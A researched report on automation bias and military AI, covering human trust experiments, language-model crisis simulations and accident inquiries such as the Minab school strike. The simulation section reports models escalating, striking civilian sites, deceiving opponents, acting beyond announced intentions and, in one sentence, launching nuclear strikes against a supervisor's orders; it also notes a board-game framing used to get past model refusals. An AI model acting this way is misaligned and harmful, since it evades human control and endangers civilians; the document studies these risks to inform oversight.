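Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 (*What is Human in Judgment*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This comparison group, which Defense One called "members of the public", had taken part in 2022 and came from all nine countries, not just the United States.

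Kahn and colleagues measured errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. The last four rows of the table cover switches of any kind.

| Measure | Young public, nine countries | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier AI rounds | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | 3.9% (20 of 516) |
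| Switched when the AI advice was wrong (model estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Switched after AI advice | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| Switched after human advice | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Switched, adviser well tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Switched, adviser still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |

The second row understates how often automation bias occurred, because it includes rounds in which the advice was right and nobody could make this error, so the third row is more useful. Its 95 percent confidence intervals are 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public and 4.4 to 12.1 percent for the cadets, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Elsewhere the paper reports overall switching rates of 23 and 14 percent, about double those in the last four rows, so the comparison between the groups is more reliable than the exact rates.

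Both groups responded about the same way to advice from a machine as to advice from a person. But the cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. However, they had assigned right and wrong advice at random to both descriptions, so the description did not indicate whether the advice was right. The cadets were sensible to heed the description, but doing so could not make them more accurate.

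Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in about 45 percent of rounds for both groups and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias. The figure is hard to accept because, if the advice was right about half the time, it would mean that people rejected correct advice nine times out of ten. Most of them had probably already answered correctly and had no reason to change their answer.

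By a rough estimate, if the AI gave the cadets 100 wrong identifications and they did as well as they had in practice, they would make the same mistake themselves in 23 cases and switch to the wrong answer in about eight more. They would stop the other 69 or so. The young public would stop only about 34, fewer than the 50 that someone could stop by ignoring the AI and tossing a coin. To be a good check on the AI, a person therefore needs to be good at the task as well as have a low rate of automation bias.

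The study does not show that military training caused the difference, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. The cadets were more often men, knew more about AI, were more likely to study science or engineering, and took the test three years later. The statistical model adjusts for several of these differences, but only an experiment that trained some cadets and not others could isolate the effect of training.

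The advice in this experiment was also wrong far more often than a useful military system would be. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate. Staff who have seen a program get hundreds of targets right may check the next one less carefully than the cadets did.

### Israeli personnel and a robot adviser

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, describes the largest military study, two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system. The abstract, which Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky explains that participants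 approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

The researchers found no automation bias, but they were comparing advice from software with advice from an intelligence officer. People who trust software less than they trust an officer may still approve too many of the strikes that each recommends.

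The result also seems to conflict with reports that Israeli officers spent as little as 20 seconds on each name from Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of such hurried decisions were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. But the result and the reports could both be true, because people in an experiment don't have to finish a list of targets before the end of a shift.

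Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied advice on a question with no agreed right answer. For three months, 62 US cadets worked in a command simulation with either a robot or a human adviser. They then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, even at the civilians' expense, 30 cadets changed their choice. Almost the same share changed it with the robot adviser (20 of 41) as with the human one (10 of 21). When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again.

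The cadets were easy to influence, but advice from a machine swayed them no more than advice from a person. Every cadet received advice, so some may have changed their answer only because the researchers asked again.

### Time pressure

If people follow bad advice more often when rushed, faster operations will make human approval a weaker safeguard just when forces rely on it most. Horowitz and Kahn found that participants switched their answers three to four percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But those rounds had a shorter time limit, hid more of the aircraft and always came last, so the effect of time alone is unknown.

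A cleaner test comes from medicine. In an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate beside each image. Half of the images in each session had a time limit. The task resembles the work of an analyst who checks a machine's reading of a satellite picture.

The AI improved the experts' performance overall, but in about 7 percent of cases it led them to abandon a correct assessment. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. The experts also relied on the AI significantly more when time was limited. The study involved only 28 people and one task, so it can't show how large the effect would be in a headquarters.

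Other researchers disagree about how conclusively studies show that time pressure makes people rely more on outside tools. *Offloading Score* (2026) cites seven studies as "robust evidence" of this. Rosbach and colleagues call the findings mixed, because at least one experiment found that people relied less on automation when time was critical. *Offloading Score* also reports an experiment that gave programmers either one hour or four, but the experiment was designed to validate a new measure of reliance. It assumes that time pressure increases reliance, so it does not independently test that claim.

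High stakes may not make people better at checking AI advice either. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake took longer to decide. They also followed wrong AI advice more often, but that difference was not statistically significant. In the Israeli study, by contrast, the prospect of civilian harm made people more wary of the software.

### What officers say about trust

Surveys of officers measure what they say about AI, which may differ from what they do with its advice. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed senior officers studying there and at the Naval War College. Each officer rated a series of imaginary cases in which the Army used a new AI technology in a large war (Lushenko 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). Lushenko randomly varied nine features of the cases, including accuracy, human control and civilian deaths, and converted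 the ratings to a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust).

The highest level of civilian deaths lowered trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest, the largest effect in the study. The highest accuracy raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate accuracy. Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with control shared between person and machine, and international regulation raised it by 0.09 compared with no regulation. Whether an adversary had the same technology made little difference to trust.

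Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, but the cases described Army forces using the technology in battle, not advice to leaders on whether to escalate a war. He expects the attitudes to carry over to strategic decisions, and suggests that researchers who disagree add questions about deterrence or ending a war. The officers also read how many civilians had died before giving a rating, whereas a commander has to decide without knowing the outcome.

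Officers do not necessarily reject a system they distrust. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports that service members doubted the merits of teaming with machines in a war against a near-equal adversary. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) found that officers can approve such technologies without trusting them. One officer in the war-college survey wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but accepted that it was a big part of the future.

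In the West Point study, more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, but they followed the AI's advice about as often as the human analyst's. Across the two groups, beliefs about AI did not predict who would follow its wrong advice.

### Evidence on remedies

How well training works as a remedy may depend on what it covers. In the nine-country study, people with a moderate background in AI switched most often, so a short introductory course could make beginners more willing to follow a machine. Practice at the underlying task may help more. Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, and Horowitz and Kahn's participants generally switched less often if they had done well when practicing. Neither study randomly assigned people to gain experience, so both findings are only suggestive.

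Showing uncertainty should help if the software is more often right when it reports high confidence. The West Point experiment did not test this, because it described the adviser's testing in general and gave no estimates for individual aircraft. The cadets' response still suggests that people will use such information, so it is important that the numbers are accurate.

Explanations have mixed results. They reduced algorithm aversion among the Israeli personnel, and National Intelligence University (2023) reported that experienced professionals were more accurate when working with more explainable AI. But *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model did not improve accuracy and made people rely more on the model's predictions, largely when those predictions were wrong. An explanation that links to the original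 image or report would therefore serve a commander better than a convincing paragraph.

Another remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the machine's advice. The West Point experiment did this, as experiments on automation bias usually do. Maven's analysts, however, see the software's box as soon as they see the image, so the rates measured at West Point may not apply to them. Recording a first judgement lets a supervisor see how often the advice changes people's minds, but it does not stop the advice from swaying them, as the robot study shows. It can also slow people down. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes a study in which people under time pressure answered faster, and about as accurately, when they saw the advice first. The remedy therefore suits unhurried work, such as reviewing a list of buildings, better than urgent decisions, such as how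 to respond to an incoming missile.

Forced pauses are promising. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), making people pause and consider the AI's advice when their trust was high reduced over-reliance and improved their decisions. Showing an "AI is thinking" message for ten seconds when trust was low did not help. A ten-second pause for each of the US Army's 1,500 targets a day would take just over four hours of staff time, which a large headquarters could easily spare.

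The evidence for limiting workload is indirect. Rosbach and colleagues' results suggest that people make smaller errors when they have more time, but none of these experiments limited the number of decisions per person. Researchers could test such limits directly by giving two groups of officers the same proposals, having one group review twice as many per hour, and counting the bad proposals each group approved.

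### Fatigue, rank and responsibility

Cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the West Point survey and earned a bonus worth 0.1 percent of their course marks for doing so. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how an officer would act in the tenth hour of a night shift, when attention is failing and a mistake could kill people. Lushenko likewise acknowledges that his survey did not reproduce the anxiety and sleep loss of a real crisis.

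Rank could matter as much as tiredness. A junior officer may receive a target that an analyst has already accepted and a general wants struck, so rejecting it means contradicting people as well as software. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, a brain-imaging study that did not involve AI, found that officer cadets felt less in control of their actions than civilians did when they disobeyed orders, even to help someone. This suggests that refusing may be harder for officers than for civilian volunteers, though it does not show that officers approve bad targets.

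Officers who expect to answer for a wrong strike may check the machine's choice more carefully, or they may approve it because rejecting it would be harder to defend if the target later attacked. Superiors can also decide in advance how much officers should rely on the machine. Kahn and colleagues point out that if official procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting error is the organisation's and not a sign of automation bias in the operator. They suggest testing this with whole teams, which would also show whether a second reviewer catches the first one's mistakes.

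## Simulated crises with language models as decision-makers

Many of the experiments on human supervisors used deliberately wrong advice. Other researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries at or near war to find out how bad the models' own advice might be.

A researcher writes a scenario and gives the model a role, such as president or military adviser. The model picks from a list of permitted actions, which might range from opening talks to launching missiles, and usually explains its choice. In the simplest tests, the model answers one question. In longer ones, several models play rival countries, a program works out the results of their moves, and the next turn begins. The researcher then scores the actions by how violent they were or whether they would have broken the law. Researchers have to repeat every test because a model can answer the same question differently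 each time.

### The first studies

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play the leaders of eight imaginary countries. All five escalated, often unpredictably, and tended to start arms races. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons, and some of their explanations cited deterrence or the advantage of striking first. Peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). The same paper describes similar results from 2025 with 12 later models, including nuclear strikes launched against a supervisor's orders.

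Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis that offered no nuclear options. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, quotes their finding that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and changed significantly with the scenario.

### Strikes on protected targets

In October 2025 Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute adapted Rivera's method for *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, a benchmark of how often models attack places that the law protects. He tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each simulation, one model played six unnamed countries in an air war lasting 14 turns. Each country could take three actions per turn from a list of 30. Half of the listed actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on "dual-use" sites such as bridges and power stations,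 and five on civilian places such as hospitals and refugee camps.

Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model. Ten were set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East, with everything else the same.

| Measure | Gemini 2.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | 17% | About a third | 67% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 0.90 | 1.50 | 3.47 |
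| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 14.8 | 16.8 | 17.4 |

Each simulation allowed up to 252 actions, with six countries taking three actions on each of 14 turns. A program choosing at random would have hit civilian sites 42 times per simulation, so even Llama mostly avoided them. But the law forbids any deliberate attack on a refugee camp, so a staff using such a model would have to catch every such proposal. Strikes on dual-use sites can be lawful if the site contributes to the enemy's military action, and the models did not differ significantly in how often they chose them.

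Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use strike an expected number of civilian deaths, based on the average of three real attacks. The values ran from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. They can be used to rank strikes by harm but not to predict actual deaths. The average expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The increase suggests that testers who ask a model only one question may miss its worst choices.

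None of the models attacked civilian places significantly more often in one region than in another. Compared with the South China Sea, Gemini chose 82 percent more dual-use strikes in the Middle East and 56 percent more in Eastern Europe, while Llama chose 48 percent more in Eastern Europe. With only ten simulations per model and region, Drinkall could have missed smaller differences. He also acknowledges that giving the models so many strikes to choose from may have encouraged aggression.

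### Payne's nuclear crises

The simulations that drew the most press attention came from King's College London. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) set Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, both models assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's move. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The actions were ranked from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models received a description of each action but not its score. The program occasionally replaced an action with a more violent one to simulate accidents.

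| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Crossed the "tactical use" threshold | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | Never |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 14%, only by accident |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 7%, by choice |

The win counts exclude games that models played against themselves, but the percentages include them. Each percentage is based on 14 appearances, so 7 percent is a single game.

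At least one side crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 95 percent of games, a figure that made many headlines. But the count includes every action ranked above that threshold, and some of those actions are threats. Claude described one of them, a strategic nuclear threat, as "staying below actual nuclear use". Models may therefore have used nuclear weapons in fewer than 95 percent of games.

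The deadline results are more worrying for anyone who wants to certify a model as safe. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and lost all of them to the other models. In games with a fixed last turn, it crossed the tactical threshold every time. Payne suggests that training on human ratings had taught it restraint that gave way when defeat was otherwise certain. However, he built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other details.

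No model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender, even when losing badly. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear threats and attacks. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but it went further than announced in most of its more violent moves.

### Later results

None of the later tests described here repeats Payne's game, but several include the same models or newer ones. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 written scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers. Threats of nuclear force appeared in 8 to 22 percent of answers, depending on the model.

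The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of the crisis questions. A headquarters that asked once would therefore not know whether the model would repeat its answer. For 24 percent of the questions, the model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others.

GPT-5.2 was tested in this benchmark, in Payne's games and in Touchent's experiment, so its results show how much the set-up matters. Touchent presented the decision as the last move of a board game against a country without nuclear weapons. The instructions said that the model's leaders expected it to win, and launching guaranteed victory with no retaliation.

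| Test | Situation | GPT-5.2's result |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation in a written crisis | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Long game against another model | Crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Game with a fixed last turn | Crossed it in every game |
| Touchent | Last move of a board game | Launched in every run in English |

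The rows are not strictly comparable, because a model has many chances to escalate in a long game but only one in a single question. Still, the figures vary too widely for any one of them to be treated as a measure of GPT-5.2's general willingness to use nuclear weapons.

For the same reason, the studies cannot show whether models have become more or less aggressive since 2024. Payne's models planned ahead, tracked their opponents' reputations and deceived them, and nearly all stopped short of choosing all-out war. Rivera's models played different scenarios, so better models are only one possible explanation for the differences.

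### Fiction, wording and goals

Models may escalate because they treat the scenario as fiction. Touchent used a board game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike. His launch rates are therefore weak evidence of what those models would recommend in a real crisis. The rates are more relevant to planning software such as Thunderforge, which compares courses of action in simulated wars. If the simulated enemy launches too readily, staff may reject a good plan or prepare for the wrong kind of war.

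Small changes in wording can alter the results as much as a change of model. In Touchent's evenly balanced scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of runs in English and 17 percent in Japanese. In another scenario, where the model was already winning and had no need to launch, it launched in 40 percent of English runs. The rate rose to 93 percent when Touchent told it to write out all its analysis in English, but was 37 percent when the same English prompt came with an instruction to reason in Japanese.

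Other researchers have found similar effects in newer models. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models in a dispute over Greenland. It reports that coercive wording made all eight escalate more and that emphasizing norms reduced escalation. It also counts harsh rhetoric and economic pressure as escalation, so the result is weak evidence about war.

In an informal blog test, *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked models whether to destroy a missile battery about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians if the strike would kill 1,000 on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck China in 10 of 12 runs when it played the United States, but never struck the United States when it played China. A related model, Opus 5.5, did not show this preference for some nationalities. The sample is small, but a buyer could easily repeat this kind of test.

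Language models' sensitivity to wording makes any single escalation rate unreliable. It is also a fault in itself, because allied staffs who ask the same question in different languages could receive different advice without knowing why.

Researchers disagree about the cause of the escalation. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, point to the texts that models learn from. Strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about ending a war or accepting defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it, and voice their doubts in private meetings, where what they say never reaches the training data.

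In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that the rules of simulated crises lead models to escalate. They simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers and let the models playing them set their own goals. The models avoided war, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

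League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and let players describe their moves freely, whereas Payne gave his models a list, so they cannot say which difference explains their milder results. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying the goals and the type of move separately. Jensen and colleagues have some evidence that giving models a list affects their choices. When they added "none of the above" to a sample of crisis questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Across all their topics, the alternatives models gave mostly combined listed options or added conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

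Both explanations could be partly right. A model trained mostly on text about coercion may still look for a compromise until someone tells it to win. Military users usually have an objective, so the version with an explicit goal may be closer to how they would use a model.

### Comparisons with people

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) quotes a newspaper headline saying AI models are more willing to start a nuclear war than their "human counterparts", and calls the headline accurate. Payne's study cannot support that comparison because no people played his game.

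Human players also escalate in wargames. Proud Prophet, an American game held in 1983, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and helped turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation, according to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025). One game does not show how often people would do this. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes AI simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and most games ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining. Its author reached similar conclusions from tabletop exercises.

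The 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues is the most relevant direct comparison of models with humans, because its human players were experts. Payne summarises it as showing that models were "significantly more aggressive", a stronger claim than the sentence Touchent quotes.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with groups of American MBA students who played the same four simulations, three of them about international crises. Both the models and the students chose more severe actions in the second round. Claude and Gemini increased the severity most, ChatGPT stayed comparatively stable, and the students were in between. The models matched the students' choices 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so random picks would have matched about 17 to 33 percent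 of the time.

The students were not officers or diplomats, and a decision is not good just because it matches theirs. Still, the result is a reason not to use these models in place of human players in a long wargame. League and Dawson report a similar problem in their Napoleonic games, where the model playing France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier in the game.

### From a bare model to a headquarters

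No military has said that it lets a language model decide whether to attack a country or use nuclear weapons, and Payne writes that nobody proposes letting one make nuclear decisions. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep people in control of those decisions. AI Frontiers argues that the fixation on AI launching nuclear weapons distracts from more realistic threats.

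Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, reply that AI can raise the risk of nuclear war even when people make the decisions, by overloading them with information, reinforcing their blind spots and speeding up a crisis. Jensen and colleagues add that a tool that readily suggests nuclear threats could make them seem normal. Scale AI, which worked with CSIS on their benchmark and is building Thunderforge, says in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) that AI should not make nuclear decisions. However, the company sells software that proposes plans to people making other military decisions.

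The simulations can show how particular versions of a model tend to behave under set conditions, and how easily that behaviour changes. They cannot predict what a fielded system would do, because its developers may have retrained the model, connected it to classified data and blocked some proposals. A filter that removed every civilian site from the target list, including residential areas and hospitals, would have prevented Drinkall's worst cases if its records of those sites were complete and up to date. Staff would also question some of the advice, though tired or hurried officers might question too little of it.

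Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that armed forces should use open-ended wargames only to look for failures in models that influence decisions, and that passing them does not prove a model safe. Among other dangers, he warns that when a language model also referees the game, its account of what happened can escalate the crisis whatever the players intended. He wants developers to produce a safety case, a documented argument that outsiders can audit, before any such game informs military plans or crisis responses.

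## Investigations of errors and accidents

Accident investigators can use recordings and accounts from people who were there to study the fear and confusion of a real emergency, which experiments and simulations leave out. Three of the four cases here are older disasters that had detailed public inquiries. The fourth, the American missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026, is harder to judge because the Pentagon has not published its findings.

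### The USS *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and Iranian fighter jets. About seven minutes later, the cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The cruiser's captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of a possible threat.

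Aegis tracked the flight correctly. The ship's recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code. But one operator reported a military code that the crew associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. He had probably picked it up from an aircraft on the ground, because his equipment was still querying the area around the airport after the airliner had left. Others then called the aircraft an F-14, and some reported that it was descending towards the ship. The crew radioed repeated warnings but got no answer.

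The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed. It blamed stress and "scenario fulfillment", meaning the crew had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack they expected. It judged Rogers's decision reasonable given what the crew had told him. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that later investigations also blamed mistakes by overwhelmed personnel. The ship had added to its crew's workload by pursuing the gunboats into Iranian waters.

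The crew misread correct data, and the ship's displays made that mistake easier to make. The large screens did not show altitude, so operators had to compare successive readings on a small one to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Later analysts pointed to the reuse of a track number as another possible cause. The system had given the flight a new number and assigned its old one to a distant American aircraft that was descending, so anyone who looked up the old number would have seen a falling altitude.

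### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

On 23 March 2003 a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew queried the jet's identification transponder and got no reply, probably because the equipment had failed. They had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen.

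The British inquiry found that Patriot's criteria for recognising such missiles covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq might have, and were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

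On 2 April another battery misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. According to Scharre, the crew had not yet decided to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired once they obeyed an order to make the launchers ready.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It concluded that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not a war in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties and Patriot faced nine ballistic missile attacks. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real attacks. The board recommended more operator control over the system's major actions.

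### The Überlingen collision, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002 a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were converging at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, the onboard system that tells pilots to climb or descend. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Russian crew to descend |
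| 36 | TCAS instructs the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Russian crew to climb faster |

The cargo crew followed TCAS and the Russian crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people on board both aircraft died, many of them Russian schoolchildren. The aircraft would have separated if the Russian crew had climbed, and the Russian airliner might have passed safely below if the cargo crew had stayed level.

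German investigators found that the controller had noticed the conflict too late and that the Russian crew had descended against the TCAS instruction. They also criticised the organisations responsible for the controller and the crew. The controller was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice his employer had tolerated for years. Technicians had switched off his visual conflict alert and main telephone lines for maintenance, and controllers in Karlsruhe who saw the danger could not reach him. International rules were ambiguous about what crews should do when TCAS and a controller gave conflicting instructions, and the Russian crew's manual treated TCAS as a supplement to the controller.

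Aviation authorities responded with the explicit rule that TCAS overrides the controller, which works only if both crews obey it.

### The strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, shortly after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* reports that the provincial governor put the strike at about 10:45 a.m. A father whose two sons died said he arrived to collect them at about 11:20 and was waiting outside when the first missile hit. He was interviewed in the presence of a local media organisation with government ties.

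A fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council places the attack between 10:30 and 11:30. According to *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), an article from the activist outlet YAC News, the mission found that two munitions hit the school a short time apart. The second struck the upper floor, where children had moved after the first.

The number of dead is still uncertain. The UN mission counted at least 156, and O'Connor gives the same total, including 120 children. Reports differ on the Iranian figures. In March the Washington Post cited state media for at least 175 deaths. In July Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cited state media for the deaths of 168 children and 14 adults, a total of 182. In September the Associated Press's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran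 strikes* gave the state media total as 168. Some reporters may have mistaken the number of children for the total. Iran's government has an interest in a high count, but the United States has not published a count.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building had once been part of a naval base belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite pictures that the Washington Post examined show a wall between the school and the base from 2015 on, separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017. The school also had its own website.

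WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* cites a person familiar with the preliminary inquiry, who said that US Central Command based the missile's coordinates on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The DIA runs a database of thousands of possible targets and assigns an organisation to keep each entry current. A source told the Washington Post that either the DIA or Central Command's own intelligence staff was probably responsible for this entry. The Post's sources disagreed about what the planners thought they were attacking. One said the target list described the building as a factory, while another knew only of an arms depot nearby.

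In the most serious allegation, CNN's sources say that databases flagged intelligence on possible Iranian targets as severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" and approved strikes, including the one on the school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) places the alerts inside the Pentagon's software for developing targets, but it relies on the same CNN reporting and does not independently confirm it. According to a headline in The Decoder, the military also missed a note identifying one of its targets as a school. If these accounts are right, a person or a database had recorded the problem before the strike.

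The UN mission concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact", rather than being hit by a stray missile or damaged by spillover from the base next door. This is compatible with the reports of old data, because a missile can hit the building its planners chose even if they are wrong about who is inside.

### The reported part played by Maven

There are conflicting accounts of Maven's role. The Washington Post reported that Maven identified targets for the campaign, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It also quoted a former senior defence official who warned against assuming that Maven or generative AI was involved in the school strike. The official said they would be surprised if the site had not already been on an older list, because the United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades.

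*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They blame the human analysts who compiled the target lists. Under normal practice, human reviewers would have rechecked the target 24 to 48 hours before the strike and could have requested a software comparison of old and new images. Nobody has established whether they did either in this case. Air Force Times later described the same sources as blaming old data fed into Maven, but Albergotti's article does not make that connection.

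O'Connor mentions media reports that attribute the strike partly to over-reliance on AI. Klare calls AI's role unclear. He says that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, staff had added the site to an AI-generated list without adequate supervision, but he also quotes officials who thought new technology was an unlikely cause.

Maven may have proposed the building as a target, moved it up the target list, or only displayed it on a map. Each would imply a different failure, and the public evidence does not show which occurred. The software's records should show when the site entered the system, how Maven ranked it and who dismissed any warning.

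Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because software could have spotted the new walls or found the school online. Some targeting experts also want automatic checks against services such as Google Maps, according to The Decoder. Such checks would be cheap and probably useful, but if commanders did bypass the existing warnings, they could have bypassed a new one too. A check would work better if a named officer had to record why the warning was wrong before anyone could approve the target.

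### The unpublished inquiry

WRTV reports that President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he was unsure, then promised to accept the Pentagon's findings. In July he told Fox News that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but he doubted that any report could be conclusive. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the United States never targets civilians.

According to Michigan Public (2026), the military opened a formal investigation in March after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault. The investigating general, who came from outside Central Command, reportedly submitted a report in April. In May the head of Central Command said the inquiry was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In October Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*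 (2026) reported a plan to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections on 3 November. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released the findings. In 1988 the Navy took less than seven weeks to publish an unclassified version of the *Vincennes* report.

A US official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved many layers, so Central Command needed more time. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because analysts normally review all the intelligence after a notable strike, and as of early July nobody had ordered that review. The official said the independent inquiry was meant to replace it, while another source said both could have gone ahead at the same time. CNN's sources added that only a handful of officers could see what the interviews had revealed. Commanders still choosing targets in Iran therefore could not learn from them.

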